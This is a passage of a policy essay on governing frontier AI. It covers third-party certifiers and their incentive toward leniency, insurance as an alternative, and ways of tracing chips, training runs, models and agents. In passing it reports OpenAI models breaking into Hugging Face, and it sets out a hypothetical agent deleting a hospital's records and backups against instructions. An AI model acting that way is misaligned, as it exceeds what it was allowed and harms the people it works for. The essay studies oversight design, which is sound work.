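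Independent assessment will probably return in some form, because the companies support it too. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill's audits in September. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

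### The race to leniency

A ban on payment by result sounds reassuring, but a certifier that receives the same fee for a pass and a fail still wants the developer to hire it again. The argument that competition will make certifiers lenient has five premises:

1. The developer chooses its certifier and can switch to another.
2. A strict certifier costs the developer more than a lenient one, in delay or in extra safeguards.
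3. The developer can tell which certifiers are lenient before it signs.
4. The certifier needs the developer's money.
5. Nobody punishes a false pass heavily enough to outweigh the fee.

Suppose a developer must hire one of two certifiers for a year, and the job brings the certifier a profit of $4 million. The developer always prefers a lenient certifier, and if both are equally strict it picks one at random. A lenient certifier that gets the job runs a 5% risk that the government will find out and revoke its licence, which is worth $20 million. Leniency therefore costs it $1 million on average. Each certifier can expect these profits:

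| | If its rival is strict | If its rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| It is strict | $2 million | Nothing |
| It is lenient | $3 million | $1.5 million |

A certifier earns more by being lenient, whatever its rival does. Both therefore become lenient, even if neither is corrupt. They make $1.5 million each on average, but would have made $2 million each if both had stayed strict.

The government can change this by catching more false passes. If it catches more than 20% of them, leniency costs more than the whole $4 million profit, so a certifier does better by being strict whatever its rival does. Between 10% and 20%, a certifier will stay strict if it trusts its rival to do the same, but it may become lenient if it suspects its rival has.

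For frontier AI, the second premise is the easiest to dispute. A developer that wants the public's trust may prefer a demanding certifier, and Anthropic has voluntarily let METR criticise it in public. But Weil points out that customers pay for safety mainly when they themselves are at risk. Since much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who are not customers, a strict certificate may win a developer few extra sales.

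The fourth premise seems to hold already. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. The fifth depends on whether anyone can recognise a false pass. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. A lenient certifier can therefore often defend its result as an honest difference of opinion.

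Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, responds to the concern about a race to leniency with a story about two invented developers that use the same lax certifier. One of them skips an expensive security fix, and an attacker steals the data of hundreds of millions of users. State attorneys general discover that the certifier had agreed to overlook some problems. The certifier loses its licence, and both developers lose their protection from lawsuits. The innocent developer finds another certifier, but the guilty one struggles to find one.

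This gives developers a good reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation, even if they have nothing to hide. But in Ball's story the investigation begins only after the theft. Revocation after the event can work against data breaches because it can still prevent later ones, but it comes too late if the first visible failure is an epidemic.

### What happened to credit ratings

Weil compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency such as Moody's grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay, with triple-A the safest grade. Investors originally paid for ratings, but from about 1970 the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead. A bank that was packaging mortgages into securities could ask several agencies for their likely rating and hire the one that offered the highest.

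The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. The rating agencies' models had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so conflicts of interest don't explain all of the downgrades. An agency with no conflict might have made the same mistake, though it would have had less reason to keep making it.

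Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn tested the effect of competition more directly in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). They studied corporate bond ratings as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch gained more of the market, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted default less accurately. This is evidence against the view that competition between certifiers raises standards.

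Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds remained useful for decades even though the borrowers paid for them. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so an agency loses little revenue if one of them takes its business elsewhere. A few big investment banks brought in most of the mortgage deals, so losing one bank significantly reduced an agency's revenue. Frontier AI, with about five developers, is much more like the mortgage business.

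Many investors were also legally allowed to hold only highly rated securities, so the banks needed high ratings whether or not anyone believed them. A certificate that protects a developer from lawsuits has the same problem, because the developer would pay for it even if everyone knew the certifier was lax.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat, in western India. The state requires heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's help and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

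They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

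Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent engineers who measured the same kind of plants found that 59% broke it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one while continuing to mislead the regulator under the old one. The problem therefore lay mostly in the incentives rather than the auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

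This experiment is well designed and found a large effect, but two features make it hard to copy for AI. First, a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and get a similar reading, whereas two teams testing whether a model can help with biological weapons may honestly disagree. Second, honest reports made the plants cleaner because they went to a regulator that already had the power to close a plant or cut off its electricity.

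It also tested most of the changes as a package, so its results don't show how much random assignment, for example, would achieve alone.

### Remedies and their costs

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient certifier. The main drawback is lost expertise. A certifier may need months to learn how a developer's systems work, and a lottery could replace it with one that knows much less. Three-year assignments would reduce this problem. Getting random assignment adopted may be harder. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new mortgage securities and similar products, but the final law only ordered a study, and regulators never set up the board.

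Pooled fees address the fourth premise. Developers pay into a common fund, and somebody else hires the certifiers. If five developers each paid $5 million a year, the fund would receive $25 million. Anthropic's $5 million would be about 0.014% of its revenue for the twelve months to September 2026, so the fee is affordable. But somebody must run the fund, and certifiers have less reason to work quickly when they no longer have to please developers. Fathom reports that Anthropic's framework already includes pooled funding.

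Back-checks, the repeat measurements used in Gujarat, would weaken the fifth premise. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which could work as a back-check if a different IVO carried it out. Back-checks would have to be frequent. If the government rechecked a fifth of all passes, and rechecks exposed false passes half the time, the government would catch only 10% of false passes. In the example with two certifiers, that is barely enough to keep a certifier strict even if its rival is strict too. Each recheck also gives another team access to the developer's secrets.

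Governments also have to reward certifiers for the right thing. *Both eyes open* (2023) mathematically models private regulators competing for AI companies' business. It warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies can adjust to how hard the regulators look, which leaves the regulators little reason to develop better tests. The paper recommends paying them unless they miss something they should have caught. This is a good rule, but it again requires a government that can recognise what they missed.

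If one IVO assesses three of the five frontier developers, the government may hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would leave all three without a certifier. American prosecutors faced this problem with accounting firms. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002, after its conviction in the Enron scandal, left only four large firms. In 2005 the Justice Department settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of prosecuting it, reportedly in part because officials feared that only three would remain.

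Certifiers would have more to lose than their licence if they were liable for false passes. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This protection is generous, but a nonprofit with $20 million couldn't pay for a $1 billion disaster, and might refuse to assess anyone if it could be sued for one.

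In July 2010 Congress made rating agencies liable as experts when borrowers printed the agencies' ratings in certain official sale documents. The agencies refused permission to print them, and sales of new asset-backed securities froze. Within days the regulator stopped enforcing its rule requiring ratings in these documents. A more moderate penalty, such as repaying several years of fees, would probably deter fewer certifiers.

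### Putting insurers in the certifier's place

Weil thinks these repairs don't address the main problem, which is that an IVO loses too little when it is wrong. He also doubts that governments can police IVOs. An agency that could review their technical judgements would have the expertise to regulate developers itself, so there would be much less reason to involve IVOs.

He proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance and letting the insurers do the verifying. An insurer could employ the same specialists as an IVO or hire an independent firm. If it approved a dangerous developer at too low a premium, it would have to pay any claims.

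Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which Fathom also cites in support of IVOs. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers worried about electric wiring. The insurers needed honest tests because they paid when buildings burned down. Weil argues that the laboratory earned its reputation in the decades when it answered to them.

Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which looks like the same conflict of interest that ruined mortgage ratings. Weil says the arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might injure. That is probably part of the reason, but since 1988 the American workplace safety agency has also recognised and audited competing laboratories that certify electrical equipment for workplaces. Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory. Supporters of IVOs can fairly cite this as a market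 in which several certifiers compete under government supervision without obviously becoming lax. However, the tests follow detailed published standards, and anyone can repeat them on another toaster.

Supporters of IVOs have two better replies to Weil. The more important is that an insurer's losses stop at its policy limit. An insurer with a $500 million policy has 25 times as much to lose as a certifier with a $20 million licence. This larger stake is an advantage for accidents of up to $500 million but makes little difference in a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil accepts that for extreme risks an insurer would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor".

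They can also point out that firms with their own money at stake sometimes misjudge risk badly. Before 2008 the insurer AIG sold protection against losses on many mortgage securities that the rating agencies had overrated. It collected small, steady payments for years while the danger grew. When the securities collapsed, AIG couldn't meet its obligations, and the government committed about $182 billion to rescue it. Weil himself says that bearing risk isn't enough for good verification and wants insurers to hold enough capital, which AIG didn't. But a developer shopping for a cheap policy would favour the insurer that most underestimated the risk, just as it would favour the most lenient certifier. If disasters are rare, that insurer might look like the best-run company in the market for decades.

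Weil's doubt about government expertise is only partly right. A regulator needs fewer people to check a sample of auditors' work than to do all of it, and Gujarat's regulator got much better information without replacing the auditors. But the people who check the tests of frontier models would have to be about as skilled as the people who run them.

The two approaches could also work together if insurers required developers to pass an IVO's assessment. Fathom lists access to insurance among the benefits that might attract companies to its voluntary tier. For ordinary accidents, the insurer would have a financial reason to reject a lenient IVO. This would help much less with catastrophes, because the insurer and the IVO could each lose only a small fraction of what the catastrophe cost.

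### A market with five customers

The market for certifying frontier AI may be too small for much competition between certifiers, which is supposed to produce better tests and lower prices. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act says it targets only a "handful of companies". If five developers each paid $5 million a year, the whole market would be worth $25 million a year. If each certifier needed $10 million a year for secure offices and specialists in biology, hacking and machine learning, the market could support only two.

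One of the two certifiers would have at most two clients, so losing one would cost it at least half its income. That would give it a much stronger reason to be lenient than most rating agencies ever had. Adding a third certifier would give developers more choice, but there wouldn't be enough money to keep all three in business.

The supply of qualified people is just as limited. METR, Apollo and several other obvious candidates already work with OpenAI or Anthropic. A law that required strict independence from the AI industry might disqualify several of the organisations that know most about frontier models, while a weaker requirement would admit them despite their ties to developers. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* notes that assessors often can't get the systems and documents they need, which makes it hard for a newcomer to build a record.

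Fathom concedes that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary tier better than the compulsory one. Certificates for hiring software or medical chatbots could have thousands of customers, so a certifier would not depend on any one of them. For catastrophic risk, certifiers could instead compete for a government appointment. The Commerce Department might invite bids every few years, judge bidders on how many deliberately hidden dangers their testers find in practice models, and pay the winners from a levy on developers. This would favor the best testers over the most agreeable ones. Developers would have no say in who tested them, and a second team could recheck the testers' work.

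Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's duty to hire an IVO starts no earlier than a year after Commerce first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work, so the duty never begins if no organisation qualifies. The bill requires an annual report to Congress on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

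## Tracing chips, training runs, models and agents

A certifier can assess only the developers it knows about, and a court can order damages only from somebody the victim has identified. Both depend on traceability, meaning records that lead back to the people responsible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking advanced chips from the factory to the organisations that could gather enough of them to train a frontier model. Records can also continue past the training run, to the finished model and the agents people build on it.

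Traceability requires records of who ran which model and when, but mostly not of what people typed into it, which would be surveillance of content. Traceability and surveillance are hardest to separate for AI agents, because an investigator may need to read an agent's instructions to find out why it did something. Traceability also differs from certification, since a record that a developer used 40,000 chips from March to June does not show whether the resulting model is safe.

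| Link | Who makes the record | Who can read it | How others can check it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and location | Chip maker and data centre | Chip maker; US officials under a pending bill | Signed replies from the chip; counts on site | In commercial use on some chips |
| Cloud customer | Cloud company | Cloud company; some chip suppliers and US officials | Ownership documents | Required at some foreign data centres |
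| Training run | Developer | Developer; EU officials on request | Repeating part of the run | Paperwork exists; technical proof is still research |
| Model version and lineage | Developer, or whoever modifies the model | Anyone, if the weights are public | Hashes and digital signatures | Tools exist; use is voluntary |
| Agent identifier | Agent's operator or host | Websites and services it contacts | Digital signature | A few early users |
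| Log of actions | Operator, host and model supplier | Whoever keeps it; others by consent or court order | Comparing separate copies | Common, with no shared standard |

### Chips and their locations

Recent Nvidia data-centre chips contain a secret key that lets them prove their identity. To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a random message, which the chip signs and returns. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds from a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the round trip was at most 1,200 km and the chip is within 600 km of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

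A quick reply shows that the chip is nearby, because no reply can travel faster than light. Network congestion can delay a reply even from a nearby chip, so a slow one is only a reason to investigate.

In *The Chip Security Act*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks on chips, puts their median accuracy at about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers 20 miles the best achievable. Either figure is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Johor.

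*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the best overview of these methods, rates 20 ways of governing computing power by how close they are to working. The ratings come from one academic's reading of published work, not from tests. Software location checks are rated "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no new science. Ansari cites an estimate that these checks would cost less than $1 million over several years, using several dozen servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500 servers. Even 500 servers would cost little compared with a single large data centre.

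The industry resisted the idea until recently. Trade associations called the technology untested. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replied that prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100 chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, but it has not given a start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips, far fewer than the nearly 880,000 that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers by May.

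Nvidia says the tool uses a small program on each server that can read the machine's condition but can't change its settings. Every day the chip measures its own low-level software and signs the result, and an Nvidia service compares this with the expected values. This check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, so it doesn't cover the H100, which vendors at a market in Shenzhen have sold openly, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

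Congress is close to making checks of this kind compulsory. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March, ZDNet Korea (2026) reported. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final version, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

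The final wording could differ from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered in June. That text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported AI chip's location and current user. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, distributes or guards the chips. Exporters might not need location signals, because the text also allows regular on-site counts or statements from a trusted American company that controls the chips.

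The June text exempts chips inside the United States from all its requirements. American frontier developers do much of their training there, so the registry would be far better at finding smuggled chips than at tracking OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Cloud customers

A developer can also rent computing power, and then the cloud company knows who is paying. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now uses this information to enforce chip controls. BIS (2026) says its new rule on remote access should stop companies from getting around those controls through data centres in third countries.

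The rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China or another listed country access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 chips.

To show that it had no such knowledge, the supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The supplier can't protect itself by failing to ask. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and that a data centre's refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. If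 the data centre starts serving a restricted customer after the sale, even a year later, it must get a licence itself.

This is the most demanding customer check on computing power described here, but its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover computing power provided as a service, and that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access. Nvidia has also urged Congress to write the rule into law.

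The rule applies according to who owns the customer, whatever the customer trains, so an American start-up could rent 50,000 chips without triggering it. A 2023 executive order went further in one respect by requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Training runs and model versions

The developer makes almost all the records of a training run. The EU AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to document details such as the computing power and time used for training, and officials can ask for the documents. But Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to verify the figures.

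Researchers have proposed a way to check a developer's record of a training run. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model and records which data came next. An inspector later picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training from one snapshot to the next and compares the results. If the developer had faked 50 of 1,000 intervals, an inspector who repeated 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. That would take 6% of the original computing power, which is a large but not absurd amount for a frontier model.

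Ansari rates this method as still needing research, and nobody has shown that it is secure at frontier scale. It also verifies only the run that the developer declares. To rule out an undeclared run, an inspector would need to know how many chips the developer has and account for the time each one spent working. The chip registry and the training record are therefore much more useful together. Meters built into the chips could supply the figures the inspector lacks, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for enough data centres to install them.

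A model's hash identifies its exact version. The developer can sign the hash with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for signing models. Signing takes little effort and is well understood, but developers can choose not to do it.

Lineage, the record of which model descends from which, is harder to trace. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, gives it a new hash unrelated to its parent's. On Hugging Face, where most open-weight models circulate, the uploader may name the parent or leave the field empty. Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models there for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They reconstructed large family trees from the parents that uploaders had named,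 but found that descendants often carried licences that broke their parents' terms and that documentation tended to get shorter with each generation.

Investigators can sometimes tell which model another was fine-tuned from without the uploader's help, because a fine-tuned model keeps answering many questions the way its parent does. Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena tested this on more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). Their method found 80% to 90% of the true descendants, and 90% to 95% of the models it identified as descendants were correct matches. That accuracy would justify opening an investigation, but it is weak evidence for a $1 billion judgment. The largest models in the test were also far smaller than frontier models.

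### Agents and their actions

Websites often can't tell an AI agent's request from a person's. To address this, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running copy of an AI system have an identifier. People dealing with that copy could use the identifier to look up, for example, who had developed and deployed it and whether it had caused incidents before.

A limited form of agent tracing is already in use. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the agent signed its web requests, so a website could confirm that they came from OpenAI's service. The signature didn't identify the customer who had given the agent its task. An operator that builds its own agent can leave out identifiers altogether, unless the websites it needs begin to require them.

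Investigators can use identifiers to find whoever is responsible for an agent, and logs to find out what it did. The operator can log the agent's instructions and tool use, the model supplier can log each request to the model, and the service that the agent contacts keeps its own log. Each log entry can include a hash of the one before, so that somebody else who holds a copy of a recent hash can detect changes to earlier entries. This doesn't help if the operator never made the entry, so investigators would rather have logs from several companies with different incentives to falsify their records.

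The EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to keep logs automatically, but a general-purpose agent may not be in that class.

### From a harmful act back to the developer

Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital group's appointment records and their backups, causing $40 million of damage. In the best case, the hospital's lawyers could follow the trail like this:

1. The hospital's logs give the time of the deletion and a network address. The address belongs to a company that hosts agents for thousands of businesses.
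2. The host's records show whose agent made the request. The operator is a billing contractor.
3. The contractor's logs contain the agent's instructions and a reference number for each request to the model.
4. The model supplier uses the reference number to find the exact version that answered, along with its hash.
5. The signed record for that hash names the developer and, if somebody fine-tuned the model, its parent.
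6. The developer's training and test records reveal whether it knew that this version tended to exceed its instructions.

Today, investigators would most likely fail to trace the agent from the hospital's logs to the contractor. Thousands of customers share the host's network addresses, and the agent had no identifier of its own. The host may never have recorded which customer made which request, or it may delete those records after 30 days, before a court order that takes six weeks arrives. A signed identifier in the agent's request would have put a reference to the contractor in the hospital's own logs.

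Even when everyone knows whose agent was involved, the company responsible may hold most of the evidence. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to ask OpenAI for a full record of what the models had done.

### What the records make possible

With the full trail, a court or an insurer could divide the hospital's loss between the companies. If the contractor's logs show that it had turned off human approval for deletions, the contractor is probably mostly to blame. If the agent ignored a clear instruction not to delete anything, and the developer's tests had shown the same behaviour, the developer should pay more. Insurers could often settle such a claim without a trial.

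Better tracing strengthens developers' incentive to take care. If victims can trace 30% of incidents to the developer responsible, an incident costing $40 million costs the developer $12 million on average. At 90%, the average is $36 million. A precaution that costs $20 million for every incident it prevents would save the developer money only at the higher rate. Even perfect tracing doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem for a catastrophe, however, because identifying the developer doesn't increase its ability to pay.

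Records of chips and electricity could reveal a large training run by a developer that has no insurer or certifier. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated maximum. The number of chips needed to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days is:

Chips = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000

With servers and cooling, 32,000 chips draw roughly 45 megawatts continuously. BLOOM, an open model trained in 2022, used about 0.15 megawatts. A chip seller, cloud company or electricity supplier would notice the larger project, though electricity use alone wouldn't show whether the computers were training AI or simulating the climate. A customer with only 750 chips, the BIS rule's threshold, would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule's customer checks would cover frontier projects by a wide margin.

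Cloud companies could also use software to detect training runs. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and network use, in tests where nobody was trying to evade detection. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs would be false alarms if training is rare. If 10 out of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind, it will flag about 500 other jobs along with nine or ten training runs. Checking only the very largest customers would remove most of the false alarms.

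Hashes can show whether people are using the certified model. If the weights are published, anyone can calculate their hash and compare it with the one on the certificate. A customer of a hosted model never sees the weights, so it has to trust the supplier or rely on protected hardware that can sign the model's answers. The hash also covers only the model, so a supplier could add a tool or remove a filter without changing it. The record should therefore list tools and filters too.

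### Objections and replies

**Cloud records miss developers that own their hardware, and these are often the richest ones.** Google designs its own AI chips, so there is no ordinary sale to record. But it can't manufacture them, and very few factories in the world can. A registry that started at the factory would cover Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and Ansari considers physical inspections of data centres feasible now. The obstacle is legal, because the June text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips in the United States.

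**Most of the useful tracing of open-weight models happens before publication.** After that, anyone can download a model and run it on their own machines, which creates no supplier log, and nobody can make them keep one. If investigators recover a copy, lineage tests might show which developer released the original, which could matter in a lawsuit against that developer. The tests would not show who had used the copy.

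**The most serious problem for chip records is that dangerous models will need less computing power.** *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, a model that now needs 32,000 chips for 90 days would need 4,000 in two years and 500 in four, fewer than the BIS rule's 750. Fine-tuning is already hard to spot because it typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training.

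Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the threshold whenever tests showed that smaller training runs had produced the same abilities. This would work for a while, but each reduction adds more universities and ordinary businesses to the register. Chip records are more useful for identifying developers at the frontier, who keep using more computing power, than for finding everyone who can match last year's frontier model. The records may therefore give the world a few years to prepare for a dangerous ability before it becomes widespread.

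**Records expose private information and trade secrets.** A cloud company can count a customer's chip-hours, and warn when the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Logs of an agent's actions are much more sensitive, and in the hospital case they could contain patients' names. The companies could keep these logs sealed, hand them over only under a court order and delete them after, say, two years. Keeping them longer would help more victims but would also expose more data to theft.

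The tracking software could itself be a security weakness. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location checks could make American chips less secure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, so adding location requires little technical change. This reply better addresses how hard the checks would be to add than whether they would be secure. The June text gives some protection because it doesn't direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

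### Records and the six powers

Traceability is most useful for getting information about developers without their consent. An insurer or voluntary certifier sees only what a developer agrees to show, but a chip maker or cloud company can record the developer's purchases even if the developer objects. These companies are private, though, and have little reason to share their records with rivals, victims or the public, so even good records may go unread unless a law or court order requires disclosure.

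Someone has to act on records to stop a training run or punish anyone. If a cloud company recognises a 90-day run in its second week, an official or a supplier has about eleven weeks to intervene, the official by issuing an order or the supplier by withdrawing its service. If neither does, the record can only be used as evidence in a later lawsuit.

Chip records work better than most of the alternatives across borders and against developers who move to escape strict rules. A developer can move from California to Malaysia, but it will probably still need chips from Nvidia or one of a few competitors. This advantage could disappear as more countries learn to make advanced chips. Ansari roughly estimates that manufacturing will stay concentrated enough for hardware controls until between 2032 and 2036. If work on chip meters began now, they would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the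 end of 2034, which may be too late. China is already building its own chip industry, and neither Nvidia's tool nor an American registry would cover a model trained entirely on Chinese chips.

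## Who could refuse to deal with a developer that stays outside

A cloud company that notices an uninsured, uncertified training run can end it by switching off the computers. The company needs only the freedom to stop doing business with the developer, not legal authority over it. A developer that rejects an insurer's or certifier's terms has promised them nothing, so private rules bind it only if someone it needs, such as a cloud company, refuses to deal with it.

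A gatekeeper is a firm whose refusal to deal would stop a developer from training, selling or raising money. It can enforce a rule only under four conditions:

1. The developer has few substitutes for what the gatekeeper provides.
2. The gatekeeper has a reason to refuse, even though refusing usually costs it a customer.
3. The law and its own contracts leave it free to refuse.
4. It can tell who is breaking the rule.

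### Browsers and certificate companies

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks that the site really belongs to the bank using a digital certificate from a company that has verified who controls the site. Browser makers decide which certificate companies to trust, and *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) explains that each maker with its own list sets its own standards for adding and removing them. The choice matters because a malicious certificate company could in theory impersonate any website.

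In January 2017, a public post questioned some certificates issued by Symantec, then one of the largest certificate issuers. The first count was 127 bad certificates. By March, Google's Chrome team had raised it to at least 30,000, issued over several years, and found that Symantec had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. The Hacker News (2017) reported that Symantec called Google's claims "exaggerated and misleading" and complained that Google had singled it out.

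Google couldn't drop Symantec overnight. Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in January 2015, and sudden errors across much of the web would have taught people to ignore security warnings. Chrome withdrew its trust in stages, which Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) scheduled to end in October 2018, 21 months after the first post. Symantec sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it. DigiCert then replaced more than 5 million certificates, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert works with its partners to move past Google’s distrust of Symantec*.

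Google moved faster against another certificate company, Entrust. In June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. From 12 November, Chrome rejected new Entrust certificates but kept accepting the old ones until they expired, so most websites did not suddenly fail. Eleven weeks later, Entrust (2025) announced the sale of its public certificate business.

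All four conditions held in the Symantec case. No website wants a certificate that Chrome rejects, and Google lost little by rejecting Symantec's. Google was free to decide what its own browser trusted, and much of the evidence was public. A dangerous ability in an AI model is much harder to see from outside than Symantec's failures were. The case also suggests that a gatekeeper will move slowly against a company that millions of people already depend on, and millions now depend on the biggest AI developers.

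### Tankers without insurers

Shipping's gatekeepers look more like the ones proposed for AI. Classification societies inspect ships and certify that they meet technical rules. Protection and indemnity clubs, mutuals owned by shipowners, insure ships against spills and collisions. The main group of clubs covered more than 95% of ocean-going tankers, according to *Overview of the Group and Club system* (Bardot, 2011).

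Ports turn uninsured ships away partly because the law requires it. The European Parliament's *Insurance of shipowners for maritime claims* summarises a 2009 directive that requires ships of 300 gross tonnage or more to have insurance when they enter an EU port. A member state can expel a ship that has no certificate, and every other member state must then refuse it entry until it produces one.

This worked well until a large country wanted to get around it. In December 2022, Western governments capped the price of Russian oil, and Western insurers gradually withdrew from tankers that carried sanctioned cargoes. The "shadow fleet" of ships operating outside the normal system had numbered about 200. By August 2025 it included 1,140 oil tankers, more than 18% of the world's total, according to the Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever*.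 The fleet has no official definition, so these counts are rough.

Tanker owners found substitutes for each thing the gatekeepers withheld. РБК-Украина's *Теневой флот РФ возит нефть по фальшивым страховкам*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that some tankers carried certificates from a German insurer that doesn't exist. The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026) counts 68 tankers that switched to the Russian flag in eight months, which gave them access to state-sponsored insurance and made it harder for foreign navies to board them legally.

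Stricter certifiers can add to the problem. The Indian Register of Shipping has removed 235 ships from its books since 2023 under a tougher sanctions policy, but Saul (2026) notes that such removals risk pushing ships into the shadow fleet.

The cost can fall on a country that was not involved. In June 2026 the tanker *Caroline Bezengi* ran aground off Oman with roughly 800,000 barrels of Russian crude. *Who pays for a shadow fleet oil spill?* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that no insurer has been identified and that the last registered owner was a company dissolved in February. A maritime risk specialist estimates that the clean-up will cost $200 million to $500 million. An international fund can pay up to about $279 million for a spill, but its spokesperson said it would not contribute because it was treating the incident as an act of war. Oman is paying for the shoreline work itself.

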